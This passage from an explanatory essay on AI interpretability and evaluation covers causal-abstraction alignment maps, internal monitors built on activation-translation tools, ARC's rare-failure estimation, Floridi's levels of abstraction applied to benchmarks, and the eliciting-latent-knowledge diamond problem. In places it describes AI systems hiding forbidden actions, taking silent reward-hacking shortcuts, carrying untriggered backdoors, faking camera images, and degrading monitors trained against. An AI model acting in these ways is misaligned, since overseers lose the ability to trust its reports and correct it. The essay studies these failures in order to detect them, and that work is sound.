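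Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that takes four bits. It checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, then checks whether those two answers agree. A network with eight hidden neurons in two rows does the same task. In the first row, one neuron computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and another computes max(0, x₂ − x₁). Their values are equal exactly when the first two bits are equal, so this pair represents the circuit's first check. Another pair represents the second check. The second row has no counterpart in the circuit, so the abstraction omits it.

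In this example, each variable of the circuit has its own group of neurons, an arrangement called a constructive abstraction. Researchers often consider this requirement too strict for large networks, where a concept may be spread over many neurons that also represent other concepts. They therefore allow an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activity in new coordinates, to be applied before looking for the variables. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with S and c was an alignment map.

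But a reversible rewriting can change what a system appears to compute. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that checks whether the first two bits are equal and separately computes the final answer from all four bits. It has no variable for whether the last two bits are equal, but one can be defined as whether the first check agrees with the final answer. With that definition, the second circuit becomes the first. The translation is exact, but changing only the first check in one circuit corresponds to changing two variables in the other, including how one of them is computed.

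### Any algorithm for almost any network

Philosophers of mind raised a version of this problem decades ago. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost anything seems to implement almost any computation. Requiring the mapping to respect causal relations was supposed to prevent this, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that it doesn't if the mapping can be any reversible function.

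Their theorem covers a network and an algorithm that solve the same task. It says that some alignment map makes the algorithm fit the network perfectly under interchange interventions, given four more assumptions:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as pieces of text can
- different inputs produce different activity in every layer
- every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output
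- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The proof shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. Since the activity in a layer identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can work like a lookup table that lists, for each swap, the algorithm's answer and a pattern of activity that makes the network give it. The assumption that different inputs produce different activity almost always holds for an untrained transformer, the usual design for language models, but only in exact arithmetic.

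Even simple maps can fit two algorithms to one network. Suppose a hidden layer just copies a, b and c, and the output neuron adds all three. If we rewrite the layer as a + b, a − b and c, swapping a + b gives exactly what the first addition algorithm predicts. If we instead rewrite it as a, b − c and b + c, swapping b + c gives what the second predicts. The second algorithm failed to fit the earlier network only because that network's hidden neurons no longer distinguished a from b, so a network that keeps all its information can fit more algorithms.

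Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps to see whether this happens in practice. They measured how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after a swap. One experiment used a small network trained on the same problem as the four-bit circuit, with a list of four numbers in place of each bit. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the coordinates, this rate was much lower in the third layer, which suggested that the equality checks were easiest to find in earlier layers. With more complex maps, the rate was almost 100% in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. These maps also reached over 80% on untrained networks.

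Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a book. Ben gave it to", where the answer is Anna. The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and returns the other one. Only the two largest models learned the task, but complex maps could align the algorithm with models of every size. The fit was 100% with untrained models, which can't do the task, so the map must have supplied the missing computation.

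One algorithm for the equality problem copies the first item and computes the answer from it in a single step. It fitted the network only about half the time, with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the information was in the network but the complex map was too small, so a map that exists in theory may still be hard to find.

### Limits on the map

The simplest response is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, a linear map fitted better during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complex map fitted almost perfectly from the start. This suggests that the linear map is the better measuring tool, though Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too. There is also evidence that networks encode some concepts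 in ways that no linear map can extract, so failing to find a concept with a linear map doesn't prove that it is absent.

Another response is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the fit was poor. This is strong evidence that the map had memorised names rather than found a general mechanism. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to explore which maps to allow. An explanation should help someone predict what a system will do in cases they haven't examined. However, the complex maps did generalise to new examples from the same distribution, so an ordinary held-out test is not demanding enough. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a relevant way, such as by using different names.

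Researchers had a similar debate about probes, small programs trained to predict a concept from a network's activity. A powerful probe can learn the concept by itself. Some proposed limiting the probe's complexity, or testing how easily it could memorise arbitrary labels, but researchers never agreed on one solution. Running the same map on an untrained network is a useful control here. If it fits equally well, the result is not evidence of what the network learned in training.

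*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in a network each variable sits. It therefore also requires that each concept can be computed from its own block of coordinates, and that changes to the block correspond to changes to the concept. This rules out some uninformative translations, but someone still has to choose the coordinates. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case which maps to use, choosing linear maps where they have reason to expect linear encoding and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

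### Internal monitoring in practice

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety within 18 months. A complete account had been difficult to achieve, while translating internal activity into text was proving practical. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar move, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

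One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are becoming harder to monitor through their text. Another is the need to investigate incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator may need to know what a model was representing when it acted, which its written reasoning may not include. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on these translation tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

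One tool, the Jacobian lens, lists concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one linear map for each layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noise from some positions spoils the average. Their improved version groups similar patterns of activity, computes a table for each group, and combines the tables using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It also removes spurious words from the results.

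The new lens is still a single linear map for each layer, but in its developers' tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the old one. Since the models were the same, a concept missing from the old lens's list could still have been present in the network. A monitor that relies on such a list can therefore report only the concepts its map detects.

Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into ordinary language. A translation can express far more than a list of words, but the translator is itself a capable language model, and it might produce a plausible account by working out what a sensible model would be thinking. Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggest this risk, although their theorem doesn't apply directly because the translator isn't a reversible map trained to match an algorithm. Altering the activity and checking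 whether the translation and the model's behaviour both change would help to distinguish an accurate account from one that is only plausible.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

Monitors examine one run at a time. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how often a model would fail across all its inputs, including failures that no test has produced. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of including a failure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes a plan to estimate the failure rate from the model's weights and a description of its inputs, without relying on samples of its behaviour.

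A problem about whole numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We can score each number +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, then estimate the average score. If we check 1,000 numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 have an odd number, the scores add up to 40.

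A sampling estimate divides 40 by 1,000 to get 0.04, which implies that 52% of all the numbers are even cases. This assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The other estimate starts from an argument that the two cases should be equally common and that one number's score carries no information about another's, so checking 1,000 numbers changes the estimate only for those numbers. It divides 40 by 2³⁰, which gives an estimated share of 50.000002%.

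The second method gives good estimates if the argument behind them is good, but may give terrible ones otherwise. ARC calls such estimates mechanistic, though it has no precise definition of the term. The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. If a model behaved well on every test and badly elsewhere, an estimate based on those tests would be wrong, but one based on how the model works might still be right.

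ARC has an algorithm of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network, when their inputs follow a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates summaries of that distribution, such as the mean and the variance, and works out how each layer transforms them. The final layer's summary gives the average output. On average over networks with random weights, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy with less computation than estimating the average output by running the network on random inputs.

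Interval analysis gives guaranteed bounds in exact arithmetic, whereas ARC's method gives an estimate that is close for most random networks. But training adds structure that random networks lack, and a harmful behaviour would be part of that structure.

ARC hopes to observe training, detect structure as it appears, and give the estimator a description of it. One reason to watch training and not just inspect the finished weights is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. But according to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into usable advice for the estimator, and continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

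Real inputs are another problem because no formula describes what people will ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about inputs from samples because the world, unlike the trained model, has not been optimised to look good. In a simple case, one could use sampled inputs to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, then calculate the network's average output from it. The error shrinks at the same rate as with ordinary sampling but starts out smaller.

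The plan also needs a mathematical function that scores outputs or states of the world, so that "catastrophe" has a definite meaning. According to the account, this is the most neglected part of the agenda. Developers could use a perfect estimator to measure how often a model's behaviour fell outside the set they had specified, but not to check whether they had specified the right set.

### Choosing what the internal record should show

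ARC's method and internal monitoring both work at a finer level, but for different purposes. ARC's method uses a network's weights, which determine its response to every input, so it can reveal failures that a finite set of tests would miss. Internal monitoring uses activity recorded during a single run, which can reveal differences between runs that look the same from outside. In Google's training run, a silent shortcut and an honest attempt might have had identical written reasoning but quite different internal activity.

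To use that difference, we have to map the activity to a simpler description. The matching condition from the first section applies here too, so the map must not give a silent shortcut and an honest attempt the same description. But a very flexible map may find a "shortcut" variable that the network never uses.

The choice of training labels can also turn a check of internal activity back into a check of the written reasoning. Suppose a developer trained a linear readout to detect the 126 hacks at the end of Google's run, and used mentions in the written reasoning as labels. About 46 of the hacks would be labelled "honest", and the readout would learn to classify them that way. Its input would be internal activity, but it would still measure whether the model had mentioned a shortcut. Labels based on the solutions would be better, but only for shortcuts that someone can recognise from a solution.

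An accurate map can also become unreliable if developers train the model to satisfy it. The penalty in Google's run made written reasoning a training target instead of evidence, and a reward based on an internal readout could do the same to the readout. ARC intends to train models against its estimates, so it wants an estimator that stays accurate during that training, but it doesn't yet have one for trained networks.

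## Behavioural tests, from the Turing test to model benchmarks

Most tests of AI systems record only what a system does when given a task, not its internal activity or written reasoning. The best known is the test for machine intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, Floridi treats this as a check at one declared level of abstraction. His analysis also applies to the benchmarks developers now cite as evidence that their models behave well.

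### The observables of the imitation game

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Floridi (2012), in *Turing's three philosophical lessons and the philosophy of information*, compares it to asking the price of a car without naming a currency. An answer of 5,000 means little until someone specifies pounds or euros. Turing's game defines the missing level of abstraction, so the question becomes whether a machine thinks at that level.

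Turing began with a version that has no machine. The interrogator knows a man and a woman only as X and Y, and has to work out from their typed answers which is the man. Floridi describes this game at three levels, each with a single observable:

- L₀ records whether the interrogator was right or wrong.
- L₁ records which player the interrogator took for the man and which for the woman.
- L₂ records the sequence of questions, the player who received each one, and the answers.

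L₀ and L₁ together show who X was, though neither does alone. For example, if the interrogator took X for the man and was right, X was the man. None of the three levels includes how long the players took to answer, what they looked like or what happened inside them.

A machine then replaces the man, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Floridi points out that "as often" implies many sessions and a statistical comparison, so the level of abstraction has to cover a series of games. Suppose interrogators make 30 mistakes in 100 games between two people and 27 in 100 games with a machine. A difference of three could easily be chance, so the machine does about as well as the man. A single game gives no frequency to compare. Floridi makes the same point about a coin, whose fairness can be observed only at a level that covers many tosses.

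A pass therefore shows that these interrogators, asking these questions by text, made about as many mistakes with the machine as with the man. The result depends on the interrogators as well as the machine, since experts might catch a machine that fools beginners. Floridi lists several variants, including a panel of interrogators, a prepared list of questions and a machine interrogator, and notes that each changes the power of the test. Critics who want the test to cover creativity or spontaneity are objecting to its level of abstraction, and can make the objection precise by stating which observables they would add.

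### Disjoint and nested levels

The three levels of the imitation game form what Floridi calls a disjoint gradient, because they have no observables in common. Floridi also uses the example of a house, where one can describe the telephone and the plumbing separately, but descriptions of the plumbing and the electricity overlap, for instance at an electric water heater.

In a nested gradient, each level describes the same thing in more detail than the last. For example, a traffic light can be described by its colour and then by the wavelength of its light. A wine list might distinguish only red, white and rosé, while a more detailed one divides each into still and sparkling. Neuroscientists use nested levels when they move from kinds of memory in the whole brain to how neurons store memories.

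Pooling the observables turns a disjoint gradient into a nested one. If one level contains the interrogator's verdict and another contains the transcript, a level with both is finer than either. So testers can refine a test by measuring the same thing more precisely or by also measuring something new, and either way they keep every distinction the old test made.

Whether a learning program counts as an agent in Floridi's sense depends on whether the chosen level of abstraction includes its code. At a level that records only the program's interactions with its surroundings, it adapts to experience. Floridi says that at a level that includes the code, it simply follows rules and isn't adaptive.

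### Choosing a level for a purpose

In *The Informational Nature of Personal Identity*, Floridi (2011) thinks that a level of abstraction should be chosen for a purpose, and that asking whether something is still the same makes no sense without one. He gives the example of a hospital that has become a school. It is the same building for someone who needs directions, because the relevant observable is location, but not for someone who wants to know what happens inside, because the relevant observable is then function. Similarly, a shipowner who has replaced every plank still owes tax on the ship, but a collector who wants the original planks won't pay the same price for it.

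Floridi argues that some levels are better than others for a given goal, so the method doesn't amount to relativism, the view that one answer is as good as another. A map of locations won't help someone who needs to know whether the building still has doctors. In his earlier defence of the method, Floridi proposed ranking levels by how well they cohere with one another, how fully they use the available data, and how well the resulting models explain and predict what they are meant to.

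The reply answers the objection that any level of abstraction is acceptable, but it doesn't settle which goal to choose. Thompson and a manufacturer could each have chosen the right level for their purpose and reached opposite verdicts on the same circuit. Likewise, a company comparing two language models may need only the share of correct answers, while a hospital may also need to know whether its doctors can check those answers.

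### What the observables mean

Floridi accepts that the statement of what an observable represents is informal. If a level's variables were just called x, y and z, readers could not tell what it described. Confusion over what a variable represents can be expensive, and Floridi gives the example of NASA, which lost its $125 million Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one engineering team used imperial units and another used metric.

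One criticism from computer science is that levels of abstraction need annotations, which are notes outside a level's formal definition that explain what its observables mean, what perspective to take on them and how the level relates to others. For example, readers can't tell from a benchmark's "helpfulness" score alone whether it records the preferences of paid reviewers, ordinary users or another language model.

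The criticism also concerns the number of levels. Floridi's gradients are finite, but a series of abstract machines can require an unlimited number of levels. No ordinary program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Floridi still allows "this program stops" as an observable, because his definition doesn't require anyone to be able to compute it. A hypothetical machine with access to this observable could tell whether any ordinary program stops, but not whether every program written for the new machine stops. That would take a more powerful machine, which would have the same problem with its own programs, and so on. Each machine adds an observable that no earlier machine could compute, so no finite gradient covers the whole series. Benchmark designers are unlikely to run into this problem, but they often leave out annotations.

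### Testing a model and testing a deployment

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that developers draw conclusions at a different level from their evidence. They write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (prompts, memory, tools and user interface), and C is the context, including the users, the task and the oversight.

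Measuring a model's weights cannot distinguish two systems that use the same model in different ways. Suppose one clinic passes each question straight to the model and returns its first reply, while another makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When asked about a drug interaction, the first system answers immediately and the second asks for the missing information.

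The argument is valid whenever behaviour depends on S or C. But it shows only that M doesn't determine B, and we can still learn a lot about B from M. A model that has never learned of a dangerous drug interaction will probably miss it in both clinics, unless the scaffolding looks it up. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that tests of models are useful for what they measure. They ask researchers to state whether their evidence concerns the model, single responses, longer interactions or a whole deployment, and to limit their claims accordingly.

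An audit of what current benchmarks measure covered ten influential ones, with an eleventh, JudgeBench, as a control, and later added five more. Two trained coders from outside the audit team read the documentation and scored each benchmark on eight dimensions: 0 if it didn't measure the dimension, 1 if it did so partially or incidentally, and 2 if it did so explicitly.

| Dimension | What the benchmark would have to score | Benchmarks with a 2 |
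|---|---|---|
| Specification | Clarifying an unclear request | Rifts |
| Steerability | Letting users control how the system reaches an answer | None |
| Verification support | Helping users check the answer | None |
| Retention | Keeping track of earlier turns | MT-Bench, CURATe, τ-bench, Common Ground |
| Grounding | Building and repairing a shared understanding | Rifts, Common Ground |
| Repair burden | How the work of fixing misunderstandings is divided | Common Ground |
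| Personalisation | Taking account of the particular user | CURATe |
| Workflow realism | Working under realistic rules and responsibilities | τ-bench |

All sixteen benchmarks scored 0 on verification support. Fifteen scored 0 on steerability, and τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools under a company's policies, scored 1.

The coders gave the same score in 92% of the 88 cases in the main audit. Most scores were low, so the coders would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. κ was 0.85 in the main audit and 0.87 over all 128 scores, but only 0.577 for the specification dimension in the main audit.

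Good agreement doesn't show that the rules were right. Vishwarupe and colleagues generally gave borderline cases the lower score and call this conservative, but lower scores support their paper's main finding, that something is missing. Their rules also give a benchmark 1 for verification support if it includes explanations but doesn't test whether they help users. Two of the added benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, arguably qualify because they rely heavily on models writing out their reasoning. Both got 0 because nobody scores that reasoning as an aid to users. A looser reading of the rules might change a few scores to 1, but there would still be no benchmark that explicitly measures verification support.

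The audit also found that richer data doesn't guarantee a richer test. Chatbot Arena, where people hold conversations and vote for the better model, scored 1 on four dimensions. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena but scored 1 on only one dimension. WildBench draws on over a million real conversations but scores single responses against a checklist. A test's level of abstraction depends on what the scorer records.

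The rubric is a level of abstraction with eight observables. Vishwarupe and colleagues took them mainly from research on how people work with computers, and they concede that another research tradition would produce a different audit. None of the eight covers whether an agent tampers with its scorer, for example.

They then tested whether scaffolding makes a difference in practice by collecting 180 transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, all now superseded, under four sets of instructions. When the instructions asked the model to help the user check its answer, Claude's average score for verification support rose from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33 under all four sets, and Llama scored highest as a plain chatbot. A developer therefore can't test the scaffolding on one model and assume it will work on another.

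### An auditor who declares a level

In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) show what it takes to state a level of abstraction in full. Their framework, which first appeared in December 2025, is for testing claims about meaning, such as "this robot's word *red* refers to red things", rather than claims about alignment.

They use Floridi's method to separate two sets of observables. The agent level contains the system's words, its internal representations, the meanings it assigns and the process that produced them. The auditor level contains the intended meanings, the measure of error, the items to test, the disturbances to apply and the thresholds for passing. No observable at the agent level may depend on one at the auditor level, so two auditors with different standards can agree on every fact about the agent and still reach different verdicts.

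In one worked example of an audit, a trained agent interprets commands on a 10-by-10 plane. RED and BLUE refer to landmarks, and the four compass directions refer to steps of length 1, so RED WEST means the point one step west of the red landmark. The agent trained on all eight possible commands except BLUE EAST and RED WEST. It succeeds on a command if it ends within 0.5 of the right point.

| What the auditor tests | Result |
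|---|---|
| Six single words | Largest error 0.098 |
| Six trained commands | 6 succeed |
| Two withheld commands | 1 succeeds |
| All eight commands | 7 succeed; largest error 0.580, for RED WEST |
| All eight, with the agent unable to use the direction word | 0 succeed |

An auditor who limited the test to the trained commands would correctly report a success rate of 100%, while one who limited it to the withheld commands would correctly report 50% for the same agent.

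The profile also shows more about the failure than a pass-or-fail test would. The agent's meanings for RED and WEST are each off by at most 0.098, so adding them gives a point at most 0.196 from the target, which would count as a success. But the agent placed RED WEST 0.580 from the target, so it had learned both words but didn't combine them correctly.

Another measurement shows why relying on random tests is dangerous. Quigley and Maynard disturbed the agent's internal state by a fixed amount in 256 random directions, which moved its interpretation by 0.095 on average. The worst disturbance of the same size moved it by 0.840, more than the whole margin for success. However, they declared a passing threshold for only one of these measurements, the effect of disabling the direction word, so the agent can't pass or fail on the others.

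### Systems that a test cannot tell apart

Two systems that agree on every observable of a test get the same result, however much they differ elsewhere. For example, two of the circuits in the first section differed but got the same result on the test bench. If chance affects the record, two systems with the same probability of producing each possible record are equally likely to pass.

Floridi gives an example from the study of artificial life. Suppose an observer plots the position of each member of a population in Oxford once every 24 hours. At this level of abstraction, humans are indistinguishable from ants, bicycles and books, since all of them move around, come into existence and cease to exist. No rule based on these plots could classify the humans as living without also classifying the books as living.

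Two language models might give identical answers to every question in a benchmark even though one has a backdoor triggered by a phrase the benchmark never uses. The value of a pass therefore depends on how many of the systems that would pass are acceptable.

### The case for behavioural tests

People often rely on tests with this limit. Floridi observes that society defines an acceptable driver by a driving test rather than by eyesight, reaction time and coordination. The test can't distinguish a careful driver from one who is careful only when an examiner is in the car, yet few people would abolish it.

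Testers can also add observables. If they suspect a particular difference between systems, they can often design a test that reveals it, as the negative inputs did for the false ReLU program. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose standard sets of scaffolding so that researchers can compare models in longer interactions. They also want developers to replace a single alignment score with a profile that shows how results change with the scaffolding and which deployments the evidence covers. Such tests are harder to run on a large scale than ordinary benchmarks, but they only have to capture the differences that matter for the purpose.

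Evidence can also be strong without being conclusive. Suppose 100 of 200 models are acceptable, and 90% of the acceptable models and 10% of the others pass a test. Then 90 acceptable and 10 unacceptable models pass, so a model that passes has a 90% chance of being acceptable, up from 50% before the test.

If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, 81 acceptable models and 1 unacceptable model pass both, and the chance that a model that passes is acceptable rises to almost 99%. If the second test instead records the same observables as the first, the same 100 models may pass again, which would leave the chance at 90%. This is why Vishwarupe and colleagues expect little from adding more benchmarks of the existing kinds.

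These figures also hold only if nobody has optimised the models to pass. If developers train against the first test until 80% of the unacceptable models pass it, 90 acceptable and 80 unacceptable models will pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model is acceptable from 50% to only about 53%.

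## A goal to protect a diamond when the model of the world changes

Developers choose a level of abstraction when they write a goal, but a learning system builds its own model of the world. The model's ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties it contains, may include nothing that matches the terms of the goal. A standard example is an AI system that has to keep a diamond safe. If the goal refers to camera images, fake images can satisfy it, and if it refers to atoms, it needs a new meaning when the system's model of physics changes. Researchers have looked for ways to translate such a goal from one model to another, and for concepts that any good model would share.

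### A false picture of the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its machinery is too complicated for the diamond's owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. The system's predictor takes a camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, another model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video would get a high rating.

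Suppose one sequence of actions locks the door, while another lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. Both produce the same video, so by the matching condition from the first section, no rule about videos can accept one and reject the other. More cameras would add observables, and Christiano and colleagues think installing them is sensible. But a system that can plan around one camera may be able to plan around ten, and the owner would have to keep buying sensors to protect against the AI that guards the diamond.

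"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for the missing observable inside the predictor. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, its calculations must somehow represent the fact that the picture is false. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts truthfully. The report's first attempt adds a network called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

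People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, so any thefts in the training data must be ones they can detect. Two different reporters would do well on this data. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is it there? | Human simulator: is it there? |
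|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft behind a false picture | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data covers only the first two rows, so both reporters get the same score. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, and they want a method that works in the worst case. If the people who label the data make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

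Better data helps only up to a point. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the tricks correctly. This would expose a reporter that imitates a casual observer, but one that imitates the most careful observer possible would go undetected and still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. AI assistants might teach people the physics, but training a network to predict well may take much less computation than training one that can also explain its predictions. In the extreme case, people could adopt the best predictive model as their own, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they could label only what the videos show.

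Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a rule for each concept. However, the model of human reasoning has a fixed size, and the rule for finding a diamond could get longer as the predictor's model gets more detailed, so the penalty could end up favouring the human simulator. Penalising computation time is more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but Christiano and colleagues found no version that was certain to work.

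The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a proposal that compares pairs of worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. The center's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an approach that tries to separate the same two cases by looking for anomalies in how the model arrives at its prediction.

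### A diamond made of atoms

A goal that refers to the diamond itself seemingly doesn't need to mention cameras. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. It imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make as much diamond as possible, but the definition would also suit a guard that must keep this number from falling.

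Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their agent's model is a list of atoms. Each carbon atom has the code 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it, and the utility function counts the 6s that are bonded to exactly four other 6s. If the agent can consider only models of this kind, it cannot directly represent the results of nuclear physics experiments. The simplest model that fits those results would describe an enormous computer, built from indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. In that model, the diamond in the vault is part of a simulation and contains no 6s, so losing it would not lower the agent's utility.

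A more flexible agent could adopt nuclear physics, but its utility function would still refer to 6s. People would naturally reinterpret a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. According to the article, nobody has even a candidate formula that would make an agent reinterpret concepts this way in general.

Writing any such formula also requires decisions that the original goal left open. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The old model described both kinds the same way, so a utility function defined on it could not treat them differently. The new model distinguishes them, so someone has to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some but not all of the mental abilities that people value in one another.

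The agent could ask its programmers, but then it would also need a definition of "programmer" that still works after the change. Another idea is to define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. This requires a model with identifiable causes, and in the vault the agent would have to distinguish the diamond from a printed picture. According to the article, the problem will probably appear long before an AI system discovers new physics, since a system may at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

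The same difficulty affects goals that only limit side effects. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent must use its own model of the world to measure its impact. As the model changes, the measure may drift from what people consider a small impact, and the agent may have an incentive to change its model so that its impact seems small.

### Carrying a utility function to a new model

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives a definite procedure for simple models, those with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The agent now has a new model, but its utility function U₀ is defined on the states of the old one.

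De Blanc constructs a map φ that sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U₀(r), summed over the old states r.

To find φ, he also constructs a map ψ in the other direction. One should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get the new model's own prediction. The sensor readings should agree as well. In symbols,

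ψT₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁,

and the same should hold with the two models exchanged. De Blanc measures each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model is certain of an outcome and the translated prediction gives that outcome probability q, the divergence is −log₂ q bits, which is 0 when q = 1 and infinite when q = 0. A program starts with random maps and adjusts them to reduce the total.

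In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. Suppose the diamond is there. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five.

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
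| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The translation is exact there, since an agent at place 5 that tries to move right stays at 5, and the calculation through the old model gives the same result. The translation is much less accurate in the middle. An agent that moves right from place 3 reaches place 4, but the calculation through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 0.36 and place 5 a probability of 0.50, a divergence of about 1.5 bits. If the diamond had been at the third of the old model's four places, the same map would have given place 4 in the new model a utility of 1 and place 3 about 0.5.

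De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. Even in the corridor, different starting points led the program to different solutions, and the map above is the best of ten runs. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and that someone can list the states of both models, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

Even a perfect search could transfer the goal to the wrong state. Suppose the old model of the vault has two states: "safe", when the camera shows the diamond, and "gone", when it shows an empty pedestal. The new model adds a third state, "faked", when the diamond is gone but the camera shows a picture of it. The only action is to wait, which leaves the state unchanged.

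If φ sends "faked" to "gone", the old model predicts an empty pedestal where the new model predicts a diamond with certainty, so the divergence is infinite. If φ sends "faked" to "safe", the sensor readings match perfectly, and the only divergence is 2 bits, because ψ must divide "safe" equally between two new states. No other map gives a lower divergence, so the method assigns the false picture the full utility of a safe diamond. The old model could not distinguish the diamond from its picture, and de Blanc's method uses only the structure of the two models.

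### Alignment as translation

In *Alignment as Translation* (2020), John Wentworth argues that translating between human concepts and an AI system's model is the central problem of alignment. Computing power and data keep getting cheaper. In the limit, software would have a model of the world accurate down to the molecules and could predict almost anything. Its users would still have to specify what they wanted, and a list of molecules has no entry for "tree", "cat" or "diamond".

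One commenter objected that an AI system would probably model the world at many levels at once, as people do. Wentworth agreed that systems with limited data and computing power often will, but gave two reasons for still aiming the translation at low-level structure. First, with enough data and computing power, a detailed model predicts best and higher levels are unnecessary. Second, translating into an AI system's higher-level concepts is easier only if they resemble ours. Wentworth sees no reason to expect them to unless the low-level structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so studying that structure would also show when an AI system is likely to share our concepts.

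Examples and rewards don't remove the problem. If people label many pictures of diamonds, the learning algorithm may still generalise from them by a different rule from the one people have in mind. People can reward correct translations only if they can recognise them. If the AI system learns the translation itself, people still have to translate one instruction, "learn what I mean".

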